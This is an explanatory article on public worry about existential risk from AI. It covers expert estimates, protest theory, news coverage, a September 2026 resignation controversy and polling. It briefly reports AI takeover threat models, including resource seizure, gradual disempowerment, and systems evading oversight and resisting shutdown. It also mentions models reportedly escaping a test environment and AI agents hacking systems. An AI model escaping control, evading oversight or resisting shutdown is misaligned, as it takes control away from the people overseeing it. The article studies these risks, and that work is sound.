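# Public concern about existential risk from AI, and whether a mass movement could form around it

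## What is feared, and how a public worry becomes a movement

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI could cause human extinction or permanently and drastically diminish humanity's prospects. For decades, mostly a small circle of philosophers and computer scientists discussed the idea. Since 2023 it has reached headlines, opinion polls and street protests, and some campaigners now hope to build a mass movement around it, as others did around nuclear weapons and climate change. Whether they can depends partly on what people fear and partly on what leads them to act. Most people who share a worry never do anything about it, and researchers who study protest have spent half a century trying to explain why.

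### The claim

In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed the best-known expression of this fear, a one-sentence statement that the world should make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the statement.

The signatories did not say how extinction would happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the core of one explanation, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Engineers might build a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, with goals that differ from what people want. More matter and energy would help it reach almost any such goal. Humans are made of usable matter ("conveniently located atoms", in Bostrom's phrase), and they depend on land and other resources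 that the system could use for something else. In this argument, people would die out as a side effect, without any malice on the machine's part.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe a slower route, which they call gradual disempowerment. Firms and governments respond to ordinary people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, people could gradually lose influence over each institution, even if no AI rebels, and these losses could reinforce one another until nobody could reverse them.

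Official documents more often use the term "loss of control". *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses it for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report names three abilities that could make this possible: evading oversight, carrying out long-term plans and resisting shutdown. ASIS, an association of security professionals, says in its summary that regaining control could be expensive or even impossible.

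Existential risks are different from the harms that AI already does or may do soon, such as job losses, surveillance, and the pollution and power demand of data centres. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a risk from malfunction but effects on the labour market as a systemic risk, as heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* describes. The two kinds of harm can overlap, since gradual disempowerment could begin with people losing their jobs and would become existential if they could never regain their influence.

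Much of the public anger about AI has causes other than fear of catastrophe, which makes it harder to judge how strong a movement against AI catastrophe might become. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reported that Americans grew more concerned about AI's environmental impact in the year to September 2026, but a town that fights a data centre over its water supply is not necessarily worried about superintelligence. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When the pollsters asked which worried them more, however, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents harming it. So many of that 73% may have been thinking of terrorists, hostile states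 or AI companies more than of a machine that nobody can switch off.

### How likely the experts think it is

The experts whose views Bengio and colleagues surveyed disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI. Some call such a loss implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve serious attention.

The largest attempt to put numbers on the disagreement dates from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half said 5% or less, but a minority with much higher answers pulled the average up to three times that. The survey also covered other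 outcomes as bad as extinction, and *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents put the chance of these at 10% or more. These figures show what researchers thought three years ago, and AI has advanced a great deal since then.

Estimates from well-known individuals range even more widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, 20% for Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and 10 to 25% for Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. The list is hard to interpret because many of the people on it never gave a time frame, and "doom" can mean extinction to one of them and permanent disempowerment to another. Sources also differ on Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 10 to 20%, but *The three main doctrines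 on the future of AI* gives his figure as 50%. All of these estimates are personal judgements, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check them against. They do show that a substantial number of people who build the technology take the danger seriously, which few campaigns can point to.

### From attention to policy

Several steps separate a warning from a change in policy, and progress on one is easily mistaken for progress on all of them. People first have to hear of the danger (attention) and accept that it is real (belief). They then have to give it weight against rent, health care and other pressing concerns (salience). Someone has to set up groups that can find worried people and give them something to do (organisation), and enough of those people have to give time or money, or turn up (participation). Finally, a government or a company has to change what it does (policy).

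A Dutch campaign of the 1980s is the classic case of how few of a cause's supporters may act on it. NATO planned to station cruise missiles in the Netherlands, and the peace movement called a large demonstration against them. The social psychologists Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema found that 74% of the people they sampled opposed the missiles, but only 4% went to the demonstration. According to *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how individuals come to join movements, sympathisers went if they had contact with the peace movement, thought that attending would have some effect, knew other people who were going, and were not prevented by illness or work.

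It doesn't take much apathy to produce a figure like that. If people have to hear from the organisers, want to go and be free on the day, and 38% of those remaining meet each condition, 74% shrinks to 4%. Even actions that take only a minute lose people. When Oegema and Klandermans later studied a petition against the same missiles, 18.2% of those who had said they would sign changed their minds within months, and 14.8% of the rest never got round to signing. Together these losses removed about three in ten of the willing. Klandermans concludes that organisers have two separate jobs. They have to persuade people that a cause is right, which Klandermans calls consensus mobilisation, and get those people to do something, which is action mobilisation.

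On AI, a gap appears one step earlier, between belief and salience. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned about human survival, but when Gallup's *Most Important Problem* asked Americans in autumn 2026 to name the biggest problem facing the country, 1% named the advance of computers and technology. Gallup's respondents had to come up with an answer unprompted, while Quinnipiac's only had to agree or disagree, so the low Gallup figure is compatible with sincere worry about AI. But politicians tend to respond to concerns that people raise unprompted. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in that year's midterm elections, and 6% included AI or data centres, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living.

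The last step can fail even where a politician is convinced. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a fundraising appeal by the campaigners da Rui and Fournes, describes a Brussels conference held by PauseAI, a group that wants a halt to the development of more capable AI. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed there with the group's position but asked for more public support, according to the appeal. The story suits the campaigners' case, but it is also what one would expect of an elected politician whose voters are writing in about other things.

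These steps don't always happen in this order. Officials sometimes adopt a policy because a few experts persuaded them, without public pressure, and a new law or a large march can draw the attention that was supposed to come first.

### Why some worries turn into protest

Scholars long held that people protest because they have a grievance, something that has wronged or frightened them. By the 1970s that explanation looked too simple because, as *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) puts it, "grievances abound while protest does not". The better question was why some aggrieved people act and most don't, and several of the answers apply directly to AI.

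A campaigner frames an issue by choosing what to call the problem, whom to hold responsible and what to demand. The same fear of superintelligence can become a story about reckless companies, an arms race between states or an unsolved engineering problem, each with its own culprit and remedy. Klandermans (2015), in *Collective Action*, reviews evidence that anger draws people into protest while fear tends to keep them out of it, and that people who feel able to change things are more prone to anger. A frightening message that blames nobody could therefore spread widely but move hardly anyone to act. Klandermans also borrows a distinction from the political scientist Thomas Rochon between the "critical communities" in which new ideas take shape and the movements that try to win acceptance for them. Ideas that flourish in critical communities don't always work in movements, and the case for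 AI risk developed in an especially technical critical community.

Movements also need money, staff and, above all, ways to reach people, and the quickest way to reach them is through an existing network. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 drew its mass support from Black churches, whose ministers led it and whose regular meetings became planning sessions. Recruiters for the American sanctuary movement of the 1980s, which sheltered refugees from Central America, also worked through churches. A shared worry about AI does not in itself give people a place to meet, so organisers must either win over unions, churches and student groups or build a network from nothing, which is slower.

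Timing also matters. Political opportunity means conditions outside a movement that make success more likely, such as a coming election or a split among the powerful. Organisers can't create these conditions at will, but they can prepare for them. Da Rui and Fournes base much of their case on the argument that a shocking event may open a brief window for a treaty, and that only a group that exists before the window opens can use it.

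The economist Mancur Olson raised a more basic difficulty in 1965. If a campaign wins clean air, or a treaty that averts a catastrophe, everyone benefits, including those who did nothing. A self-interested person will therefore leave the work to others, and if everyone does this, the work doesn't get done. This is the free-rider problem, and survival is an almost pure example of a shared good. Olson's solution was the selective incentive, a benefit that only participants receive. Critics replied that somebody has to provide the incentives, which raises the same problem again, and that Olson's theory explains inaction much better than participation.

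After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, local residents set up an organisation to prevent a restart and monitor the clean-up. Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13% of the residents who agreed with its goals took part in its activities. *Micromobilization* reproduces the reasons the other 87% gave. Just 5% said that others could do the job, the answer Olson's theory predicts. Far more, 26%, had not known that the organisation existed, 18% were busy with family and personal matters, and 8% said nobody had invited them. People may be reluctant to admit that they left the work to their neighbours, but never having heard of the group is a believable excuse, and one that organisers can address.

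### Downs and the fading of attention

A movement also has to outlast news coverage. Downs (1972) argued in *Up and Down with Ecology* that public interest in many domestic problems follows a five-stage cycle. In the pre-problem stage, conditions may already be bad, but only experts and interest groups care. In the second stage, the public becomes alarmed, usually after a dramatic event, and is euphorically confident that society can fix the problem quickly. In the third, people realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to give something up. In the fourth, interest gradually declines as some people grow discouraged, others get bored, and another issue enters its own second stage. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, though the agencies and programmes that governments created at the height of the alarm usually survive.

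Downs thought a problem was likely to go through this cycle if it did not directly harm most people, arose from arrangements that benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and was not very exciting in itself. Existential risk from AI fits the first two conditions closely. The third is less clear, since films about rogue machines have drawn large audiences for decades.

The cycle is a rough guide. Downs expected interest in the environment to fade more slowly than interest in most issues, and critics have pointed out that attention can last for long periods and that related issues can sustain interest in one another. News about data centres or lost jobs might keep people interested in AI long after the shock of the extinction warnings fades, or it might draw attention away from those warnings. The cycle does suggest that campaigners have limited time to act, because in the United States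 government activity in a policy area has usually peaked along with public concern or soon after it.

### Insiders, outsiders and what counts as a movement

For most of its history, the effort to prevent an AI catastrophe has involved little public mobilisation. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes an "inside game" in which advocates take jobs at AI companies, in government and at think tanks, and press for caution there. Their results include transparency rules in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later rescinded. An outside strategy relies on pressure from an organised public through letters, votes and protests, and its supporters hope that politicians would find the resulting gains harder to undo. Campaigns can combine the two, as British opponents of slavery did when they lobbied members of Parliament while building popular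 support.

Only the outside strategy needs a movement. Klandermans, following the political scientist Sidney Tarrow, describes collective political action as a challenge to elites or authorities by people who share a purpose and a sense of solidarity. Such challenges amount to a social movement when they last.

That gives a usable test for AI. The activity has to continue through the months when the news is about something else, so a single march or a week of alarmed posts after the release of a new model would not pass. There have to be organisations that can call on the same people again and that make their demands public. If most of the people involved earn their living from the cause, they are a professional lobby rather than a movement. Participants also need a shared purpose, so screenwriters who strike over AI clauses and neighbours who oppose a data centre belong to a movement against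 existential risk only if they come to share its aim.

A mass movement needs a smaller share of the population than the term suggests. Klandermans writes that even mass mobilisation rarely involves more than a few per cent of a population. Between 2002 and 2010, some 6 to 7% of people in 16 European countries reported joining a lawful demonstration for any cause in the previous twelve months. Even one per cent of Americans, though, is more than three million people.

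## How warnings of AI catastrophe became news

To recruit even one per cent of a population, campaigners need far more people than that to have heard of the danger. Most will hear of it through the news or social media rather than from philosophers or computer scientists. Communication scholars have argued since the 1970s that news coverage has more influence on which subjects people think about than on what they conclude, an effect they call agenda-setting. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, cite Swedish research in which issues that got heavy coverage in the traditional news came to seem more important to the public over time, while issues that got little coverage showed no such effect. If the same is true of AI, occasional stories about extinction will do little for a movement, and campaigners will need heavy, sustained coverage.

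So far it has come in bursts, most of them with an obvious trigger.

### Before ChatGPT

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than three million New York Times articles published from January 1986 to mid-2016. They extracted over 8,000 paragraphs that mentioned AI or robots and paid three online workers to read each one and mark the hopes and fears in it. By the end of the period, the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of the technology was more than three times what it was in the 1980s. The fear was still rare. The workers found only 231 mentions in thirty years, even though Fast and Horvitz counted a mention if just one of the three workers marked it. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one.

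The risk of AI catastrophe was in the news before any celebrity took it up. In 2009 a front-page story covered a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California, and an article that year described computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to humans losing control. Coverage of AI in general began to rise steeply at the end of that year, though Fast and Horvitz could not say why. Progress in neural networks is at least as likely a cause as the Asilomar meeting.

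The best-known early warnings came in 2014. Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the argument about machines with the wrong goals. Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, and Elon Musk compared AI research to summoning a demon. From 2010 to 2015, "doomsday" was among the keywords most closely associated with New York Times articles on AI, alongside "driverless vehicles" and "start-ups". But Hawking and Musk made headlines because they were already famous, and neither was an AI researcher. Readers also had little personal experience to compare with the warnings, since no AI system they could use at home seemed threatening.

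### The spring of 2023

That changed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Four months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter, signed by researchers and company executives, calling for a six-month pause in developing AI more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru replied the same month that the real problems were immediate, including bias and disinformation. No company paused, but according to Bruinsma and colleagues, much of the media's attention then turned to long-term risks and the fear of extinction.

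In May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he had once thought general AI was decades away but no longer did. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released the one-sentence statement on extinction. Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* reported that the 22-word statement had over 350 signatories. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* lists Bill Gates and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them.

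The statement was short because its signatories agreed on little else. They differed over what the threat would look like and how to stop it, and Dan Hendrycks, who ran the Center for AI Safety, did not want to push for a menu of 30 possible interventions, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Q&A* (2023) recounts. Because the statement left all of this out, executives could sign it without promising to slow down, as the pause letter would have required, and journalists could print it whole. CNN (2023) opened its media newsletter that day with a paragraph that read only "Human extinction." Readers learned who was frightened without finding out what the signatories wanted done about the risk.

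Commercial incentives helped too. Ryan Heath, then a journalist at Axios, told Freethink that it "in no way surprises me that the negative scenario gets more clicks" (*Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*).

### How much of the news was about extinction

Anyone who remembers the headlines of 2023 might suppose that extinction dominated coverage of AI. Researchers who have counted the articles found otherwise.

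Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the broadest count, in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*. They gathered English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024, and downloaded the full text of 42,853. With the help of a language model, they found 16,312 that reported some harm or danger and sorted those by type. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of the 16,312. This category included loss of control and AI-triggered nuclear war as well as extinction. Harms to society, such as lost jobs and political deception, appeared in 50.6%, and legal harms, such as invasions of privacy, in 32.9%. Of the six categories they compared, only environmental damage was less common than existential risk, at 1.86%.

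The 7.24% is a share of the articles about harm. It equals just under 3% of all the articles the researchers downloaded, or about 1,200 in almost three years. The figure is approximate because paywalls and dead links kept the researchers from reading nearly three-quarters of the articles they had selected, and the language model's categories often differed from those of the human coders who checked it.

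Existential risk appeared in 9.1% of the articles on harm in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% of those in left-leaning ones. By region, it was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%, and least common in Africa. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, looked more closely at American news sites. It found that when left-leaning outlets covered "AI safety", they tended to write about weak systems, such as chatbots whose safeguards are easy to break, while right-leaning ones wrote more about systems strong enough to annihilate humankind. These findings predate the arguments of 2026 and suggest that the fear of extinction did not start out as a left-wing cause in the American press.

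Two other studies compared coverage before and after ChatGPT. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) searched articles for language associated with danger. The share of articles containing such language rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and language of warning became up to three times as common. Much of this was vague, with more references to unspecified "AI risks". Bruinsma and colleagues searched Swedish newspaper opinion pages from 2000 to October 2023 and found 74 pieces that were really about AI. Pieces about near-term risks multiplied after ChatGPT, while pieces about long-term or existential risks increased more modestly. Most of the 74 made no central argument about risk.

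A review of research in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concludes that coverage of AI has mostly followed the industry's lead and is far from dominated by critics. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports that journalists at three newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil were more nuanced and critical between 2020 and 2023 than that reputation implies, but neither account describes a press preoccupied with doom.

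Counting articles, however, gives a paragraph on an inside page the same weight as a widely discussed front-page story. The extinction warnings of 2023 came from famous people at a few well-publicised moments, so more people probably noticed them than a 3% share would suggest.

### A lull, and then a revival

Attention to these warnings probably fell after 2023, though the evidence is thin. Techdirt's *2024*, a review of that year, describes an AI panic that peaked and then fell, with a backlash against the people who had raised the alarm. But this is the impression of one long-standing critic of the warnings. Allaham and colleagues could have tested it, because the articles they analysed run to October 2024, but they published only one figure for the whole period.

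The warnings continued. In May 2024, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, two leading figures in the company's safety work, resigned, and Leike wrote on X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that the post had 6.1 million views and suggests that much of the public saw the departures as another episode in OpenAI's boardroom quarrels.

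Search data can be a misleading measure of public concern. Google searches for "AI risk" and "AI safety" jumped on 5 June 2025, stayed high for eight weeks and dropped back on 2 August. No event in the news fits those dates well. Public interest usually fades gradually, so the abrupt start and stop look more like a change in how the searches were generated or counted than eight weeks of public alarm.

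New publications brought the subject back in 2025. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a paper sceptical of the warnings, describes a "dramatic resurgence" that year and gives two main examples. In *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues imagined month by month how AI systems might surpass and then overpower people. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, appeared in September. In October the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement was stricter than the 2023 letter, and its signatories came from further outside the industry. They included Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, as well as Hinton and Bengio.

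Warnings became more frequent in 2026. Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February, warning that "the world is in peril". Daniel Roher's documentary *The AI Doc* brought the argument to cinemas. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and persistent critic of AI alarm, accused the film of making its most extreme interviewees look reasonable to mainstream viewers. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed a ban on superintelligence. In July an open letter called on the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. More than 1,100 people who worked at leading AI companies signed it, among them OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's co-founders. Two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a sealed test environment shortly before. Bill Gates added a warning in August.

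### September 2026, day by day

On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He had worked for three years on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, at OpenAI and then, for the last four months or so, at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone before the decade is over, and that the two companies were "gambling with our lives".

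Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), publicly replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Israel Hayom (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that he replied minutes after the resignation became public, while The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* dates the reply to the following day.

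By Wednesday the story had spread beyond the technology press. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 110 million views. Two more Anthropic researchers backed him. Samuel Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Bret Baier interviewed Coxon on Fox News, and the public television programme PBS News Hour ran a seven-minute segment, *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). The same day Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, joined the company's board and safety committee. He wrote that if anyone built superintelligence without better alignment, he expected people to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die.

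On Thursday 10 September, Fortune (2026) put the count at over 150 million views. The AI researcher Leo Gao published his own post the same day. Politicians had already begun to respond. The Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models.

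Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI issued a statement on the 14th. The same day, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press article *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (September 2026). He was responding to a controversy that had begun with a staff resignation six days earlier.

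After that, journalists increasingly covered the argument itself. On 18 September the public radio programme On the Media spent its first twenty minutes on the competing stories people tell about AI (WNYC, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate*). On the 22nd Linehan (2026) complained in the Irish Times that media coverage had left readers short of answers, in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* Coxon went on Fox News again, said that Trump could be a great person to make a deal with China, and agreed with the president that predictions of climate doom had been overplayed. That may have helped with some conservative viewers, but it is unlikely to have pleased the climate campaigners whose experience and members an AI movement might want. By 24 September Bode (2026), a technology journalist who thinks the press had fallen for industry hype, was writing about the news cycle in the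 past tense ("Spoiler: nothing changed") in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*.

### How staff posts became world news

Coxon's argument was not new. Hinton and Amodei had already put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, but neither drew a comparable reaction. Leike had made similar complaints about OpenAI in his resignation post, which got about a twenty-fifth as many views as Coxon's. Sharma's got about a million views in its first 48 hours, while Coxon's passed 150 million in roughly the same time.

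One difference was the response from current staff. Companies can dismiss a former employee as disgruntled or ill-informed, and Coxon had been at Anthropic only briefly, but they cannot easily dismiss the person who runs their alignment research. Newport, a commentator on technology, found the staff responses more shocking than the resignation. Some people read Hubinger's post as marketing, since Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. Coxon, though, had little to gain from the flotation, because he left two months before any of his shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

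Yet current employees had spoken up before. The July letter had far more signatories, and more senior ones, but it did not cause a comparable uproar. It used policy language to request tools for pacing development, whereas Hubinger wrote that AI could kill all humans and gave a number. Axios suggests that the number meant different things to different readers. Inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be a way of saying that nobody knows. To most other people, it sounds like Boeing's head of safety announcing a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft will end in catastrophe. A plain warning from someone with inside knowledge, confirmed by colleagues who still worked at the company, made a better story than any earlier warning.

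Lichtenberg puts more weight on timing. When Hinton left Google, most people were still marvelling at ChatGPT, and there was no wider anger at the industry for his warning to add to. By September 2026 Americans had turned against data centres, and local opposition had blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of the year. The governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, had moved to restrict it. A series of incidents in which AI agents hacked into systems had also made losing control of machines seem less remote. All this probably made people more willing to believe the worst of AI companies. But it can't be the full explanation, because Sharma's resignation drew little notice even though it came in the month when opinion on data centres began to turn.

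Luck may account for some of the rest. Lichtenberg borrows the idea of an availability cascade from the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. In an availability cascade, people repeat a claim they have just seen, which makes it seem more plausible to others, who repeat it in turn. In the related information cascade, people see so many others endorse a view that they reasonably adopt it without judging it for themselves. Something trivial can start a cascade, such as which accounts share a post in its first hour. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience isn't evidence that he was right, and it doesn't measure how many people agreed with him.

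Fortune wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views rather than people, and someone who sees a post three times can add three to the total. The number still shows the contrast with earlier posts, which X counted in the same way.

Once the post had spread that far, its popularity became a news story. Editors with no interest in alignment research could report that millions of people were reading a warning about the end of the world. The Daily Wire, a conservative site hostile to the whole affair, listed Variety, TIME and NBC News among the outlets that ran stories.

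### Does the pattern fit Downs's cycle?

The spring of 2023 looks like the alarmed second stage of Downs's cycle. Downs also expected euphoric confidence in a quick solution at that stage, but the statement showed little of it and offered no solution. If Techdirt's account is right, the quieter year that followed looks like the cycle's decline in public interest.

The burst of attention in September 2026 doesn't fit Downs's cycle well. Going by views on X, it was far larger than the reaction to the resignations of 2024, and it reached senators and a president within a week. An issue in Downs's last stage shouldn't attract that much attention. The most likely reason is that the problem kept changing. Downs was describing problems that stay much the same while the public gets bored of them, but AI systems became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, and each advance or accident gave journalists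 something new to report. Bruinsma and colleagues describe an earlier study of English-language news on generative AI that found spikes in coverage around major breakthroughs and policy debates. The record fits a series of short cycles, each with its own trigger, better than one long cycle.

The next burst of coverage may not be bigger than the last. The New York Times wrote steadily less about AI after 1987, when progress stalled and funding dried up, until coverage reached its low in 1995. A slowdown in the technology could reduce coverage again.

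Within each burst, attention still seems to fade about as fast as Downs would predict. The most intense phase in September 2026 lasted roughly a week, and after 16 days critics were declaring the story over. Nobody has yet published a count for 2026 comparable to the one by Allaham and colleagues, so it is unknown how far coverage fell after that or whether it settled at a higher level than before. Going by Gallup's survey that autumn, interest in the story had not become a settled priority either.

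Climate change shows that even a cause with a large, long-lived movement can lose news coverage. Global coverage of it has fallen 38% since a peak in 2021, according to a University of Colorado count reported by Grist, though the planet has kept warming. Wars and daily news from the Trump administration took its place. AI campaigners will face the same competition, and they have fewer organisations to keep people involved when coverage drops.

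### Whose warnings get covered

Scientists have given the warnings most of their credibility. Journalists were still citing Hinton's departure from Google three years later. Readers of Swedish opinion pages encountered AI mainly as a subject for experts, since academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces on it, compared with 15 by people from companies, 14 by politicians, 10 by people from non-governmental organisations and four by people who worked in both business and academia.

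Executives can get coverage almost whenever they want, and CNN's newsletter on the 2023 statement named Altman and Hassabis first. But they sell the product they are warning about, so their motives are easy to suspect. By 2026, a chief executive calling AI dangerous was no longer news.

Warnings from staff who quit have drawn both the largest response and some of the smallest. Resignations suit news stories because they happen on a particular date and centre on one person, who has usually given up money or status to speak. Views ranged from a million for Sharma to 150 million for Coxon, so a campaign could not count on the next resignation getting wide attention. Organisers also can't schedule or repeat resignations.

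The books *Superintelligence* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gave people an argument to cite for years, and a documentary can hold an audience for an hour and a half, far longer than a post on X can. No figures allow a fair comparison between their reach and that of the resignations, because a view on X may last a second while reading a book takes days.

Politicians were mostly the last to get involved, with Cruz, Sanders and the British MPs all reacting to a story that others had started. They may matter more than that order suggests, because they can use hearings and bills to keep an issue in the news after coverage of the original event has faded. Sanders was already arranging a briefing for senators on AI's "extraordinary dangers" for the week after Coxon's post. Politicians may also sway opinion directly. Research by the Swedish political scientist Sören Holmberg, cited by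 Bruinsma and colleagues, found that in the 1980s and 1990s Swedish voters took their views on computers and robots from their parties' representatives more than the representatives took theirs from voters. American parties are looser and their politicians follow public opinion more closely, so politicians like Cruz and Sanders may well have less influence.

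## What opinion polls show

If American politicians follow public opinion more than they lead it, polls may shape what they do about AI. Pollsters published many results in the weeks after Coxon's resignation. Most respondents were worried about what AI could do to humanity, but far fewer thought extinction likely, and very few put AI among the issues that mattered most to them. Campaigners and sceptics can both accurately cite these results to support their views, so the exact questions matter.

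### The polls of autumn 2026

The Quinnipiac University Poll interviewed 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). In the poll, 73% were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned and 35% who were somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

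Two more polls reported on 18 September had similar results. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) described a Politico poll in which most Americans believed that AI could destroy humanity. All the respondents in these polls lived in the United States, and opinion elsewhere may be quite different.

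Majorities also wanted AI companies to slow down. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

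In a Quinnipiac poll that offered four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% of respondents chose slowing down. Another 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, the option closest to what PauseAI demands. Over three-quarters therefore wanted companies to move more slowly than they do now. Support for a pause could be higher or lower than 30%, because some who chose slowing down might accept a pause if the only alternative were full speed, and some who chose stopping may have had in mind a short safety check rather than a halt lasting years.

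Regulation had even more support in the same poll, with 86% in favor of making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed. Many respondents would not see slower development as a drawback. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. A harder test would be to ask respondents whether they would still want the standards if China pulled ahead or prices went up.

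In an AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately and did not have to choose between them. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% said that neither party could do a good job.

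### Being concerned and expecting extinction

A few months before the Quinnipiac poll, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a much lower number. Of 3,008 registered voters polled between 29 May and 3 June, 27% said it was likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The difference in dates, or between voters and adults in general, can't plausibly explain the gap between 27% and 73%, which probably comes mostly from the wording of the questions.

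Someone can be concerned about an outcome and still think it unlikely. A respondent who accepts 5%, the median answer that AI researchers gave in 2023, has good reason to be concerned but should still say that extinction is unlikely. Quinnipiac also asked about systems that could "potentially threaten" survival, and people may defeat a threat, whereas Jain's respondents had to say that humanity would probably die out.

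"Concerned" is also an easy word to agree with. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026), a British polling company, asked 1,099 adult US citizens how they felt about advances in AI and let them choose any number of words. "Cautious" was the most common answer, at 54%, while 47% chose "concerned" and 38% "skeptical". The question covered AI in general, which should give more people some reason for concern than extinction alone would. If Quinnipiac had offered milder words, some of the people who said they were "somewhat concerned" might have chosen "cautious" instead.

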